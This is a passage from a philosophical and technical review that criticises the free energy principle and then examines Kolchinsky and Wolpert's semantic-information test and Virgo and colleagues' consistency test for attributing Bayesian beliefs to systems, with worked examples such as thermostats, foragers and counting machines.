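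Defenders often compare the free energy principle with the principle of stationary action in physics, from which one can derive the motion of a pendulum, a planet or a light ray. Physicists do not test that principle directly. They write down a formula for a particular system, derive its motion and compare the result with observation. If the prediction fails, they blame the formula rather than the principle. Defenders say that, similarly, only specific models built with the free energy principle can be tested.

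This is a good answer to the complaint that the principle is unfalsifiable, but if we accept it, we can no longer use the principle to support specific claims about organisms. Some AI safety researchers have made this criticism. The principle of stationary action does not explain why stars burn hydrogen, since it would hold equally well in a universe where they did not. Similarly, the need to minimize free energy does not explain why organisms learn a model of their environment. A simple organism that evolved in a perfectly uniform environment would have no use for learning and would not evolve the machinery for it, yet the free energy principle would still apply to it.

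The comparison also sets a standard for the specific models. A physicist who has studied one pendulum can predict how another will swing if its string is twice as long. A generative model fitted to an animal's behaviour should likewise predict what the animal will do in new conditions. A close fit to the old behaviour is not enough, because of a result in statistics called the complete class theorem. As *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) states it, for any behaviour and any preferences there are some prior beliefs that make the behaviour optimal.

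Suppose someone carries an umbrella every day. They might think rain is likely and mildly dislike getting wet, or think rain is unlikely and hate getting wet. Both explanations fit the behaviour. To choose between them, we could show the person a reliable forecast of a dry week and see whether they leave the umbrella at home. Seth and colleagues ask for this sort of test, which could show that the person has a belief about rain, but we could not use the free energy principle to predict the result.

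### Kinds of particle

Another reply is that things infer in different ways, so the principle can apply to everything without equating a stone with a person. Friston and colleagues use three distinctions to sort "particles", their term for anything with an inside and a boundary. They consider a system's whole path through time, and call the most likely path, which it would follow without random disturbances, the path of least action.

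| Distinction | What decides it | Inference it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Inert or active | Whether the boundary includes active states | An inert particle can only estimate what is outside; an active one can also change what it senses |
| Dissipative or conservative | Whether random knocks affect the particle noticeably | A conservative particle acts as if weighing the cost of sensations against the information they bring |
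| Ordinary or strange | Whether active states directly influence internal ones | A strange particle's beliefs cover its own actions as well as its surroundings |

The categories are nested. A conservative particle is an active particle whose random fluctuations are negligible, and a strange particle is a conservative particle whose actions do not directly influence its internal states.

#### Inert and active

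An inert particle has sensory and internal states but no active ones, so its inside cannot affect the outside. Friston and colleagues show that one can simulate its most likely internal path as a Bayesian filter, a method engineers use to estimate things like an aircraft's position from noisy readings. However, they say their definitions rule out panpsychism, the view that mind is present everywhere. They argue that nobody could observe whether an inert particle, such as the interior of a black hole, infers anything, so claims about what really exists or has a mind can concern only active particles.

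This doesn't rule out much. Being unable to observe something is no evidence that it isn't there, and the equations describe inert particles as inferring. A Markov blanket is also only a statistical condition, so it doesn't prevent anyone from looking inside. Friston and colleagues themselves mention that neuroscientists use invasive methods to observe what is behind the brain's blanket.

A stone seems to count as active. In Friston and colleagues' picture of a cell, the surface is sensory and the protein filaments just beneath it are active. We can divide a stone similarly by calling its outermost skin sensory, the next layer active and the rest internal. The air warms the skin, the core warms the layer beneath the skin, and the air and the core affect each other only through these two layers. The claim also requires the path of an object's internal states to encode a belief about the outside.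 If random effects are negligible, the core's temperature depends on the surface's past temperatures, so a stone may well meet this condition too.

#### Dissipative and conservative

Friston and colleagues remark that all macroscopic particles are arguably conservative, because in a large object the random knocks average out. That would include stones. It would also give them something like curiosity, because for conservative particles the paper derives the formula

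surprisal of a path = expected cost − expected information gain

A path here consists of the particle's active and internal states. It is more probable when the sensations that go with it have lower surprisal and reveal more about the outside (the information gain). The most probable paths therefore look like those of an agent that seeks familiar sensations and also wants to learn.

A thermostat shows how easy this is to achieve. Suppose its sensor reads cold 20 percent of the time, mild 60 percent and hot 20 percent, and it turns a heater on only when the reading is cold. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses single readings instead of whole paths, considers only the heater, and assumes that the room's temperature fully determines the reading.

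| Heater | Probability | Surprisal | Expected cost | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.785 | 0.562 |
| On | 0.2 | 1.609 | 1.609 | 0 |

In each row, the cost minus the gain equals the surprisal. The heater is usually off because the room is usually warm. We could instead say that the thermostat usually keeps it off because this has a lower cost and is more informative, but the formula would fit any device whose readings completely determine its output, whatever the device was for.

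The full formula, which includes the internal states, allows even less curiosity because the expected information gain is zero. By definition, a particle's internal path already encodes everything the boundary reveals about the outside, so once we know that path, the sensations add no information.

Simulated agents can be curious because they use predictions about future sensations. In one of Friston and colleagues' examples, an agent looks at a picture and considers whether it shows a face upright, upside down or rotated. The agent predicts what it would learn by looking at different parts of the picture, then moves its eyes to the most informative part. The researchers gave the agent this ability to compare possible actions, which a stone lacks.

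#### Ordinary and strange

In a strange particle, active states affect internal states only through what the particle senses, so the internal states must infer the particle's own actions as they infer everything else. Friston and colleagues illustrate this with a fish. An observer sees the fish hunting for food, but the fish, on this account, believes it is being carried through the water in a way that happens to bring food to its mouth. They say that beliefs about its own actions give a strange particle a kind of agency and a sense of self.

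This distinction does exclude stones. Strangeness requires one-way influence from the inside to the active states, which takes a special arrangement of parts. In a stone, the core and the layer around it directly warm each other.

A thermostat can have that arrangement. For example, its control voltage could rise smoothly as its sensor cools and control a heater across the room, which could affect the voltage only by warming the air and then the sensor. If random effects are negligible, this thermostat seems to meet the definition of a strange particle, which would mean its voltage encodes a belief about what its own heater is doing. The belief would be accurate, since a high voltage goes with a hot heater. But no part of the thermostat uses the belief, and few people would credit a thermostat with a sense of self.

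Friston and colleagues place thermostats near the bottom of the scale. They say that a thermostat has only one degree of freedom for representing its surroundings, so it shows a weak sort of sentience that may be trivial. They seem to mean that a system with a richer interior can have richer beliefs. But richness has to mean more than the number of internal states, because otherwise a pebble, which has roughly a trillion times as many atoms as a bacterium, would rank above it.

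Friston and colleagues also distinguish particles by how far ahead their models reach. A particle with a short horizon responds by reflex, as a bacterium does when it swims toward food, and one with a long horizon can be curious. This distinction comes much closer to what separates a person from a thermostat, but they deliberately leave the length of the horizon vague, and the definition of a strange particle doesn't specify it.

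### What separates the cases

The grading works best where it relies on something other than persistence. A thermostat and a bacterium both persist behind boundaries, but *E. coli* also has a brief memory, and some animals can compare actions they have not yet taken. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, note that liberal accounts of cognition extend it even to bacteria, and distinguish organisms that regulate themselves from those that can also consider what would happen if they acted differently. We have to study an organism's memory and choices to find out where it belongs, because we can't tell from its persistence.

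One might reply that only living things really maintain themselves. Friston and Stephan (2007) said that a plant exchanges matter and energy with its environment and stays away from equilibrium, whereas a stone is largely at equilibrium. Van Es and Kirchhoff, in *Between pebbles and organisms* (2021), see some merit in this distinction but point out that stones exchange energy too, for instance by releasing heat. A flame is a harder case for this reply because it is far from equilibrium and consumes fuel, as an animal does.

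Van Es and Kirchhoff propose that autonomy separates modelers from other objects. They borrow the term from enactivism, which explains mind through the self-production of living things. An autonomous system in this sense is a network of processes that sustain one another and would stop without one another. This criterion distinguishes a bacterium from a stone, and it fits Nave's contrast between a bacterium and the control centre of an electricity grid. A candle flame is still hard to classify, because its heat vaporizes the wax that feeds it and it does not relight itself after going out.

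An example that van Es and Kirchhoff use for another purpose shows why some such condition is necessary. In an egg-and-spoon race, we can treat the egg as internal, the spoon as the boundary and the runner as the environment. As long as the egg stays on the spoon, the forces on it remain within narrow limits, so the egg persists behind a boundary whose states stay in a characteristic range. But the runner does all the balancing.

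Van Es and Kirchhoff want to express autonomy with the tools of the free energy principle, and they may well succeed. The result would be a useful definition of a living system. But it would exclude eggs and stones only because of the added condition of autonomy, and we would still need an argument that a system knows something about its surroundings because it produces itself.

### The dilemma of scope

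Defenders have to choose how strict the principle's conditions should be. The version based on whole histories, or paths, is loose because it needs no steady state. As *On Bayesian Mechanics* states it, for any given path of sensory states, the most likely path of the active and internal states minimizes a free energy or is at least a stationary point of one. If this covers everything with a boundary, we cannot use it to identify which things know something.

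The steady-state version is stricter, but Aguilera and colleagues found that its requirements hold only in a narrow range of cases that may not include living things.

The conservative limit has a similar problem, because requiring random effects to be negligible would favour a steam engine over a bacterium. A pendulum or a steam engine is so large that random knocks hardly affect it. A bacterium is much smaller and may contain only a few copies of some important molecules, so chance significantly affects what it does.

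A defender could look for intermediate conditions that admit all living things and nothing else. There is no reason to think this is impossible, and requiring autonomy is a serious attempt. But persistence and a boundary are not enough, since the things we want to exclude have both.

Ramstead, who has defended the principle against many of these criticisms, raised the issue in the abstract for the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (17 September 2026). He lists some of the things people have taken the principle to be, including an empirical principle, a mathematical theory of every "thing" and a theory of consciousness, and says it is hard to see how it could be all of these at once. He then asks whether the principle is "too good to be true, or too true to be good".

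The answer seems to depend on the version of the principle. The 2013 lemma was meant to derive correct beliefs from a steady state and a Markov blanket, but it does not hold. The version that covers anything with a boundary is true, but too general to be useful for deciding whether a rock in orbit has learned anything about the Earth. It may still be useful for other purposes, such as writing equations for systems whose parts interact.

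## Testing whether information helps a system survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a test of whether information helps a system survive. They call any statistical correlation between a system and its environment syntactic information, and they call the part that causally helps the system to keep existing semantic information. A bird that forgot where it had hidden its seeds might starve, so its memory of their location would count as semantic information. A rock in orbit might hold a detailed record of human affairs, but that record would be only syntactic information because it does nothing to preserve the rock. Their proposal ties meaning to persistence, as the free energy principle does, but unlike the principle it allows for things that persist behind a boundary and have no meaningful information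 about what is outside.

### How the test works

To run the test, a researcher has to choose where to divide the world into system and environment, which joint distribution of their states to start from, how long to wait (the timescale τ), and how to measure viability (V).

Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure a system's viability as the negative of its entropy. They cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2<sup>46,000,000</sup>. A system spread over many arrangements is therefore almost certainly dead, so low entropy is necessary for staying alive, but it is not sufficient, because a system can be reliably in one dead state. If the researcher can list the states in which the system is alive, the probability of being in one of them is a more direct measure.

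The next step is to scramble the correlations:

p(system, environment) → p(system) p(environment)

Each state of the system stays as common as before, and so does each state of the environment, but the pairing is now random. The researcher lets the actual and scrambled versions run under the same dynamics until time τ and compares them. The difference is the value of information:

ΔV = V(actual, at τ) − V(scrambled, at τ)

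Kolchinsky and Wolpert apply this test to three cases in thought experiments. Swapping rocks between fields barely changes how many crumble to dust within a year. Swapping hurricanes between stretches of warm Caribbean sea barely changes how strong they are an hour later. But if we move food-caching birds to random places in the forest, they can't find their caches, and more of them die within the year. The value of information is therefore very low for rocks and hurricanes and high for the birds.

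A hurricane fails this test even though, like a flame, it is far from equilibrium, so the test does more than detect an active metabolism. Flint's rock and the Watt governor also fail, because each would last without its correlations with its environment.

Full scrambling reveals whether the correlations matter but not which of them do. To find out, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble only some of them. They sort the states of the environment into groups and let the system keep its information about which group the environment is in, while removing its information about which member of the group it is. They then look for the grouping that preserves the least information while leaving viability at its actual value. This optimal intervention supplies the remaining definitions:

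| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Amount of semantic information | The information that remains under the optimal intervention |
| Semantic efficiency | That amount divided by all the syntactic information |
| Semantic content of a state | The probabilities of the environment's states, given that state of the system, under the optimal intervention |

The test has two main versions. Stored semantic information concerns correlations that exist at the start, such as the bird's memory of its caches. Observed semantic information concerns what the system picks up along the way, as when a bacterium repeatedly senses the direction of food. The second version uses transfer entropy, which is how much information the environment's present state provides about the system's next state when we already know the system's present state. To scramble this information, the researcher keeps the starting point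 the same but changes the dynamics so that the system responds to an average over possible environments instead of the one it is in.

### A forager with two memories

Suppose food is equally likely to be at site A or site B. A forager remembers one site as having the food, and its memory is right 90 percent of the time. It can visit only one site, so it goes to the one it remembers, and it survives only if the food is there. If viability is the probability of survival, the forager's actual viability is 0.9. Scrambling makes its memory independent of the food's location, so viability drops to 0.5. The value of information is the difference, 0.4.

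The memory holds 0.53 bits of information about the site, because knowing what the forager remembers reduces the uncertainty about the site from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. Here, the only way to scramble any of this information is to scramble all of it, which lowers viability, so all 0.53 bits are semantic.

Suppose the forager has a second memory that perfectly records whether a distant coin landed heads or tails. This adds 1 bit of syntactic information, for a total of 1.53 bits. Scrambling the coin record doesn't affect survival, so the amount of semantic information is still 0.53 bits, and the semantic efficiency is 0.53/1.53, or about 0.35. If the forager remembers "site A" and "heads", the semantic content of its state is a 90 percent chance of food at A and an even chance of heads, even though its record of the coin is perfect.

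LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, prove that the forager could not do as well with less information. In their model, a challenge takes one of two equally likely forms, each needing a different response, and a chain runs from the challenge to a memory, then to an action, then to a result. If the result is wrong with probability ε, every link in the chain must carry at least 1 − h(ε) bits, where h(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable that is yes with probability ε. An error rate of 0.1 requires 0.53 bits, which is exactly what the forager has. The proof assumes that the challenge can't affect the result by any other route.

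Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulated a similar agent in a row of five locations. The agent starts in the middle, can eat food from one step away, and knows exactly where the food is, which amounts to 2.32 bits of information. But if the food is in any of the three middle locations, the agent can eat it at once, so it gains nothing from knowing which one. The optimal intervention groups those three together, which leaves 1.37 bits of semantic information and an efficiency of about 0.6. The value of information was 22.1 bits of entropy. Dividing this by the 2.32 bits gives a ratio of 9.5, which compares the benefit of the information with the minimum resources needed to acquire it. The benefit depends heavily on the entropy assigned to the dead state, which they set at 100 bits.

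The relation between information and success can be simpler for a population. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, review work showing that the information in a shared cue can determine how much the cue raises a population's maximum growth rate. Suppose all the foragers in a population receive the same cue about which of two sites is right, the cue is 90 percent reliable, and only those at the right site live to breed. If they all followed the cue, the population would die out the first time it was wrong. The population grows fastest in the long run if nine tenths follow the cue and one tenth go to the other site. It then grows 2<sup>0.53</sup>, or about 1.44, times as much per generation as it could without a cue.

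### A bead whose correlations do not help it

The three beads on springs give a different result. The system is the inner bead μ, its environment is the other two beads, η and b, and the test starts from the steady state. Viability is the negative entropy of μ, so the bead counts as more viable when its position is less spread out.

After a time τ, the state of the chain is exp(−Uτ) times its starting state, plus the effect of the noise since then, where U is the precision matrix. Write E for exp(−Uτ) and C for the starting covariances. The correlations between the inner bead and the other two contribute this much to the later variance of μ:

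2E<sub>μμ</sub>(E<sub>μη</sub>C<sub>ημ</sub> + E<sub>μb</sub>C<sub>bμ</sub>)

Both covariances are positive (1/18 for η and 1/9 for b), and so are the entries of E, because every off-diagonal entry of U is zero or negative. The whole contribution is therefore positive. Scrambling sets the two covariances to zero and changes nothing else, so it lowers the later variance of μ.

The value of information is thus negative for every τ greater than zero. The effect is largest at τ ≈ 0.15, where scrambling reduces the variance from 0.278 to 0.266 and the entropy by 0.03 bits. When the inner bead is to the right of its resting point, its neighbour is usually to the right too, and the spring between them slows the inner bead's return. After scrambling, the neighbour is as likely to be on the left as on the right, so on average it no longer slows the return.

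This result doesn't depend much on using entropy. The inner bead's position follows a bell curve with or without scrambling, so a lower variance also means the bead is more likely to be within any fixed distance of the resting point.

Under the free energy reading, the inner bead encodes a belief about the outer one, but the correlations behind that belief make the inner bead slightly worse at staying near its resting point. A theory that starts from persistence can therefore attribute a belief to a system whose information about its surroundings does not help it persist.

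However, the inner bead still has a nonzero *amount* of semantic information, because Kolchinsky and Wolpert count every bit that affects viability, whether it helps or harms. The bead has at most 0.076 bits of information about the other two beads. So it fails the test only if we require the value of information to be positive. That requirement seems better, because the aim was to find information that helps a system survive.

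### Simulated foragers and planets

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the test to a more realistic forager. It travels across a plane in a straight line, burning fuel, until it senses food within a distance R. It then turns toward the food and eats it once it is within a shorter distance r. They measured viability as the forager's expected lifetime. They scrambled its information by adding random errors to its sense of direction, and simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 noise levels.

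R was four times r, so a forager aiming up to about 14 degrees to either side of the food would still pass close enough to eat it. A sense of direction with errors spread evenly over that range carries about 3.6 bits. Greater precision hardly lengthened the forager's life, but much lower precision shortened it greatly. This threshold stayed the same when the forager's speed or way of searching changed, because it depends only on the ratio of r to R.

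Sowinski and colleagues also derived a formula for a forager that sets off in a random direction each time it senses food. At the speed used in their main simulations, the formula gives an expected lifetime 0.83 times as long as a full tank of fuel would last. The foragers start with half a tank, so one that never ate would have a lifetime of 0.5 on the same scale. A forager can thus owe a good part of its lifetime to food it finds by chance, and the test rightly doesn't count that part as a benefit of information.

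The original definition of semantic information allows no loss of viability. A perfect sense of direction contains infinitely many bits, and each further bit shortens the forager's route slightly, so this definition would count all of them as semantic. Sowinski and colleagues get a finite answer by using a threshold that disregards small losses. This is sensible, but someone has to decide how small a loss to disregard.

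A more serious difficulty is that running every possible intervention, as scrambling requires, is computationally infeasible for all but the smallest systems. *Exo-Daisy World* (Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank, 2024) therefore leaves out the scrambling step. The paper builds on Daisy World, a model of a planet where black daisies absorb sunlight and white ones reflect it, so that changes in their numbers keep the temperature steady. It adds random fluctuations in the star's light and defines viability as the expected share of the habitable area that daisies cover. It reports how the correlations between the daisies and the planet change as the star brightens, but without scrambling it can't establish which correlations the daisies need.

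Bartlett and colleagues discuss a laboratory experiment that might do better. Researchers would put self-copying molecules in a flow reactor and alternate between weak and strong light, which favour different molecules. If the mixture retained some memory of the recent light, its output should rise in proportion to the information that one period of light carries about the next.

### How much depends on the researcher's choices

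Bartlett and colleagues describe viability as an emergent property of the system's own dynamics. Kolchinsky and Wolpert more cautiously say that the scientist supplies the viability function, although it may be possible to derive one objectively. Their caution seems right, given that the studies above measured viability by entropy, lifetime and the area covered by flowers.

Whether information helps a system survive can depend on the timescale. A bird's memory of its caches has almost no value over an hour, because the bird won't starve that quickly. The memory has a lot of value over a winter, but none over a century, because the bird will be dead with or without it. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) notes that its calculations also depend strictly on when one measures viability.

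The choice of boundary between system and environment also matters. *Exo-Daisy World* has only four variables, yet they can be divided into an agent and an environment in 14 ways. LuValle and colleagues studied a ring of cells in which a central region follows one rule and the rest follow another. In one case, widening the region from 6 cells to 20 reversed which side had more influence on the other, though it also changed the rule that some cells followed.

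The starting distribution is the least obvious choice, and the result for hurricanes depends heavily on it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert swap hurricanes only between places with warm water and cool air. If we included land in the environment and waited two days, random swaps would destroy many hurricanes, because they form over warm sea and weaken quickly over land. The hurricane's correlation with warm water would then have a high value for its survival.

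Observed semantic information has the same problem. Suppose we place blocks of salt at random, half in a desert and half on a rainy coast, and that a month of rain dissolves a block. After three months, only the half in the desert are left. Suppose we then scramble the influence of the weather, so that each month every remaining block has a 50 percent chance of dissolving wherever it is. Now only an eighth survive three months. The survival probability is 0.5 without scrambling and 0.125 with it, so the information has a positive value. The salt has acquired one bit of observed semantic information about where it is, even though it only dissolved or stayed intact.

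To make the test objective, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundary, timescale and starting distribution that maximize a measure of semantic information. They would then count a system as an autonomous agent to the extent that the measure is large. This would remove the researcher's discretion, but it would also select the conditions under which hurricanes and salt score highest. The test gives sensible negative results when a researcher with good judgment sets it up, but that researcher may already have a view about which systems know things.

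### Harmful truths, useful falsehoods and idle knowledge

Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that their theory allows for mistakes, because information can have a negative value. They simulated an agent that knows exactly where the food is and moves away from it. It has the same 1.37 bits of semantic information as the agent that moves toward food, but the value of that information is −13.7 bits instead of 22.1. "Misrepresentation" is an odd word for this, since the agent's information about the food is accurate and the fault is in what it does next.

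LuValle and colleagues isolate this problem with a pair of controllers. Each senses one of two possible challenges, stores it and acts on it, with error rates of 10, 5 and 10 percent at the three stages. The controllers differ only in that one reverses its action. Every link carries the same amount of information in both, yet the controller that reverses its action succeeds 21.2 percent of the time and the other succeeds 78.8 percent of the time. No measure of information alone can distinguish them. Measuring viability can, but a low score doesn't show whether the system had a false belief or misused a true one.

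One way to separate information from its use is to ask what the information would be worth to an agent that made the best of it. Sudo (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Learning*, values a device's memory by the extra work, in the physicist's sense, that the device can extract by reading it. The comparison is with a device that has no access to the memory and has worked out the best strategy without it. Applied to the forager, this gives a different answer from scrambling when the sites are unequal. Suppose food is at A 80 percent of the time and the memory is still 90 percent reliable:

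| Situation | Survival |
|---|---|
| The forager uses its memory | 0.90 |
| It follows a scrambled memory | 0.64 |
| It has no memory and always goes to A | 0.80 |

The memory's value is 0.26 by the scrambling method and 0.10 by Sudo's. Some of the harm from scrambling comes from trusting a bad memory rather than from lacking a good one. Sudo's value is never negative, because an agent making the best use of a memory can always ignore it. Sudo also proves that a device's memory can record any number of extra bits without becoming more valuable. But Sudo's method measures what an ideal user could do with the information in a specified set of tasks, so it doesn't describe what the information does for the system that has it.

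Useful false beliefs raise a different problem. Villagers might avoid a swamp because they think it is haunted, when the real danger is malaria. Scrambling the link between their fear and the swamp would send some of them into it, so their information has positive value. Its semantic content is whatever the fear correlates with in the environment, which is malaria. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's account therefore treats the villagers as having true information about disease and misses their false belief about ghosts. As with beliefs in the free energy principle, the content comes from the actual statistics, so it cannot be systematically wrong about them.

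People also know many true things that make no difference to how long they live. Someone who can name the moons of Jupiter has information about Jupiter, but scrambling it would not normally shorten their life. Similarly, a bird may remember where it cached its food but live in an aviary where a keeper feeds it. Its brain could be in the same state as a wild bird's, yet its memory would count as meaningless under this test. That may be acceptable in a theory of what information is *for*, but it rules out the test as a general account of knowledge.

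### Past selection and self-preserving information

Teleosemantics, an older approach in philosophy, explains a state's meaning by its evolutionary history. A frog flicks out its tongue at small dark spots. Natural selection favoured this response because such spots were usually flies, so on this view the frog's inner response to a spot refers to flies. A frog that snaps at a small pellet rolled past by an experimenter has therefore made a mistake. A steady-state density could not provide grounds for attributing this kind of error to the cell moved to a new pond.

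Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject teleosemantics for their purposes because it applies only to things that have undergone natural selection, which excludes nonliving systems and may exclude synthetic organisms. They also want a theory that depends on what a system does now. Suppose an exact copy of a food-caching bird came together by chance, with a matching set of caches around it. The copy would find its food as well as the original does, so its memory would have the same value under their test. The memory would mean nothing under teleosemantics, because the copy has no history. Their test seems to handle this case better than teleosemantics does, though teleosemantics seems to handle the frog better. Both are still persistence tests, because selection preserves a trait only for its effects on survival and reproduction.

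The physicists David Deutsch and Chiara Marletto also connect knowledge with persistence, but they regard knowledge as information that can cause itself to remain in existence. A gene, for example, helps to build organisms that copy it, and it can outlast any of them by millions of years. Because a honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, its information about an intruder has a negative value if the bee is the system. But the genes behind the sting survive in the colony that the bee defended, so they contain knowledge by Deutsch and Marletto's criterion.

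This criterion doesn't require truth either. A chain letter that falsely promises bad luck to anyone who doesn't copy it can circulate for decades. Deutsch and Marletto could reply that the letter does contain knowledge about how to get people to copy letters. That seems correct, but the sentences in the letter are not about that.

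## Testing whether internal states update as beliefs should

A tally of coin flips can record how biased the coin is without helping its owner survive. Such a tally carries no semantic information, so counting it as knowledge requires a test that doesn't depend on survival. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) proposes a test based on how a system's internal states change. If the states encode beliefs, each piece of evidence should move the system from a state that encodes the old belief to one that encodes the updated belief given by Bayes' theorem.

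### Machine, map and model

A machine, in this theory, has internal states μ, inputs s and an update rule γ(μ′|μ, s), which gives the probability that a machine in state μ moves to state μ′ when it receives input s. To attribute beliefs to the machine, an observer has to add an interpretation map ψ(η|μ), which assigns each internal state a probability distribution over hidden external states η, and a model φ(s|η), which gives the probability of each input for each hidden state. Because the observer supplies both, η need not correspond to anything real.

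The map and the model together imply a prediction about the next input, ψ(s|μ) = Σ ψ(η|μ) φ(s|η), where the sum runs over η. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever γ(μ′|μ, s) is greater than zero,

ψ(η|μ) φ(s|η) = ψ(s|μ) ψ(η|μ′)

for every η. The left side is the prior times the likelihood, and the right side is the probability of the input times the posterior. In words, whatever state the machine enters after an input must encode the Bayesian update of the belief it encoded before.

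Suppose we say that a cell's chemistry now encodes an 80 percent probability of sugar, and that its receptor is as reliable as before. If the receptor reads "off", the chemistry has to move to a state we have matched to a one-third probability of sugar. If the next reading is also "off", it has to move to a state we have matched to a probability of one seventeenth. A cell whose chemistry merely copies the latest reading fails the test, because the second "off" leaves it in the one-third state.

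This version of the equation assumes that the hidden state stays fixed. For a changing world, Virgo and colleagues replace φ with κ(η′, s|η), the probability that the world moves from η to η′ and produces input s. The copying cell can then pass. If sugar in the observer's model has an independent 80 percent chance of being present at each reading, the cell needs only the latest reading. So the same cell can pass or fail depending on the observer's model.

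### Two counting machines

One of Virgo and colleagues' examples is a machine that keeps two counts, i for heads and j for tails, both starting at 1. Each flip adds 1 to the matching count. An observer can read the machine as learning the coin's bias η, its probability of landing heads. The interpretation map assigns to the state (i, j) a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to η<sup>i−1</sup>(1−η)<sup>j−1</sup>. Here is what happens with two heads and a tail:

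| Input | State | Encoded density for η | Predicted probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | (1, 1) | 1 | 1/2 |
| Heads | (2, 1) | 2η | 2/3 |
| Heads | (3, 1) | 3η² | 3/4 |
| Tails | (3, 2) | 12η²(1−η) | 3/5 |

We can check the last step against the equation. The prior times the likelihood of tails is 3η² × (1−η). Multiplying the predicted probability of tails, 1/4, by the new density also gives 3η²(1−η). The other steps work in the same way. The machine only adds 1, but its states correspond exactly to the successive beliefs of a statistician who started with no opinion about the bias.

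Another machine keeps only the difference k, the number of heads minus the number of tails. The same three flips take it from 0 to 1, then to 2, then back to 1. We can't read it as learning the bias in the same way, because a head followed by a tail returns it to its starting state of 0, while the statistician would now think an extreme bias less likely. But k is enough if there are only two possible coins, one that lands heads 75 percent of the time and one that lands heads 25 percent of the time. Each head triples the odds in favour of the 75 percent coin and each tail divides them by three, so the correct probability for that coin is 1/(1 + 3<sup>−k</sup>). Over the three flips, this probability goes from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.9, then back to 0.75.

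### What passing the test does and doesn't establish

The equation does not include the actual environment, so beliefs can be consistent and wrong. If the coin really lands heads 60 percent of the time, then after 100 flips k will be around 20, and the difference machine will encode odds of about 3.5 billion to one for the 75 percent coin. This is a lasting, systematic error of the kind that was hard to describe using the free energy principle, because the principle takes the model from the actual statistics.

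The equation also doesn't constrain how the machine responds to inputs that the model rules out. Virgo and colleagues give an example in which one state encodes certainty that the hidden state is 1, and under the model the input will then always be 1. If the input is 2 instead, the machine may jump to any state at random, and the interpretation still counts as consistent. This seems too lenient, since we can learn a lot about what someone believed from how they respond to an event they considered impossible. Virgo and colleagues mention stricter versions as possible future work.

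A consistent interpretation doesn't require a steady state either. The counting machine never returns to a state it has left, so it has no steady-state density, but its interpretation is consistent at every step.

Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which all its states encode the same belief, and many machines have no other. If a given input can take a machine from one state to either of two others, those two states must encode the same posterior. So if a finite machine can move at random from any state to any other, whatever the input, all its states must encode the same belief. Virgo and colleagues prove this and expect something similar to hold in general.

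This result is harsh for physical systems, because thermal noise makes almost any transition possible and the equation ignores how improbable a transition is. Taken literally, it would mean that the beads on springs, cells and probably laptops have no informative beliefs. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar equations exist for approximate inference. Without such an equation, somebody has to decide which transitions are rare enough to ignore.

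A machine can also have several interpretations, and its dynamics give no reason to prefer one. The difference machine works just as well for a pair of coins that land heads 90 and 10 percent of the time, but then k = 1 encodes a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.75. The hypotheses need not be about coins, as long as they give the inputs the same probabilities. Because the two counts determine their difference, every interpretation of the difference machine also applies to the counting machine. Virgo and colleagues suggest that a designer's intentions or natural selection might favour one interpretation, but neither is part of the machine's dynamics.

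This freedom is a serious problem if we want to exclude Flint's rock. An ideal recorder stores every input it receives and does nothing else. Each history of inputs leaves it in a different state, so an observer can choose any model, calculate the posterior for each history and assign it to the matching state. The assignments are always consistent, so the recorder passes under every model, although the observer has done all the inferring. To rule this out, we need to restrict the interpretation map, for example by requiring it to be simple.

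### How the theory has developed

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) later extended the equation to machines that act on a partly hidden world, and *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) considers how to attribute goals as well as beliefs. *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* (Virgo, 2023) shows that a machine can count as a correct filter if there is a suitable map from it to an ideal filter, whose states are themselves probability distributions. For example, the Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects, stores only the centre and spread of a bell curve, and the map takes those numbers to the curve.

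Baltieri and Virgo (2026), in *Bayesian updates from coalgebraic determinisation*, connect this to a classic technique in computer science, which replaces an automaton that has several possible next states with a deterministic one that tracks the set of states the original might be in. They show that Bayesian filtering comes from a general form of the same construction, provided that one accounts for every output and not only the last.

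*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) contains the result closest to Friston's claim. It considers a deterministic agent coupled to a deterministic environment. An observer chooses a "good set" of their combined states, such as those in which the agent is alive. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a set R that the pair never leaves once inside. For each of the agent's states, the observer can then attribute to the agent the belief that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with that agent state. These beliefs are sets of possible environment states, not probabilities. They update consistently because the pair stays in R, so the new belief never excludes the environment's actual state.

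So every good regulator, including one that regulates only itself, can be interpreted as having a model of its environment. This is very close to what Friston wanted to derive from persistence, and the proof needs neither a steady-state density nor the synchronization map σ. But Virgo and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it is always that the environment is somewhere in R, whereas a detective's beliefs change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues say that much remains to be worked out about what makes an interpretation non-trivial. They also stress that the observer chooses the boundary, the goal and the set R.

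### Beliefs in a small trained network

Trained neural networks allow a more demanding test. Researchers can generate the training data themselves, calculate the correct belief after every input, and check whether a map too simple to do the inference itself can recover that belief from the network's internal states.

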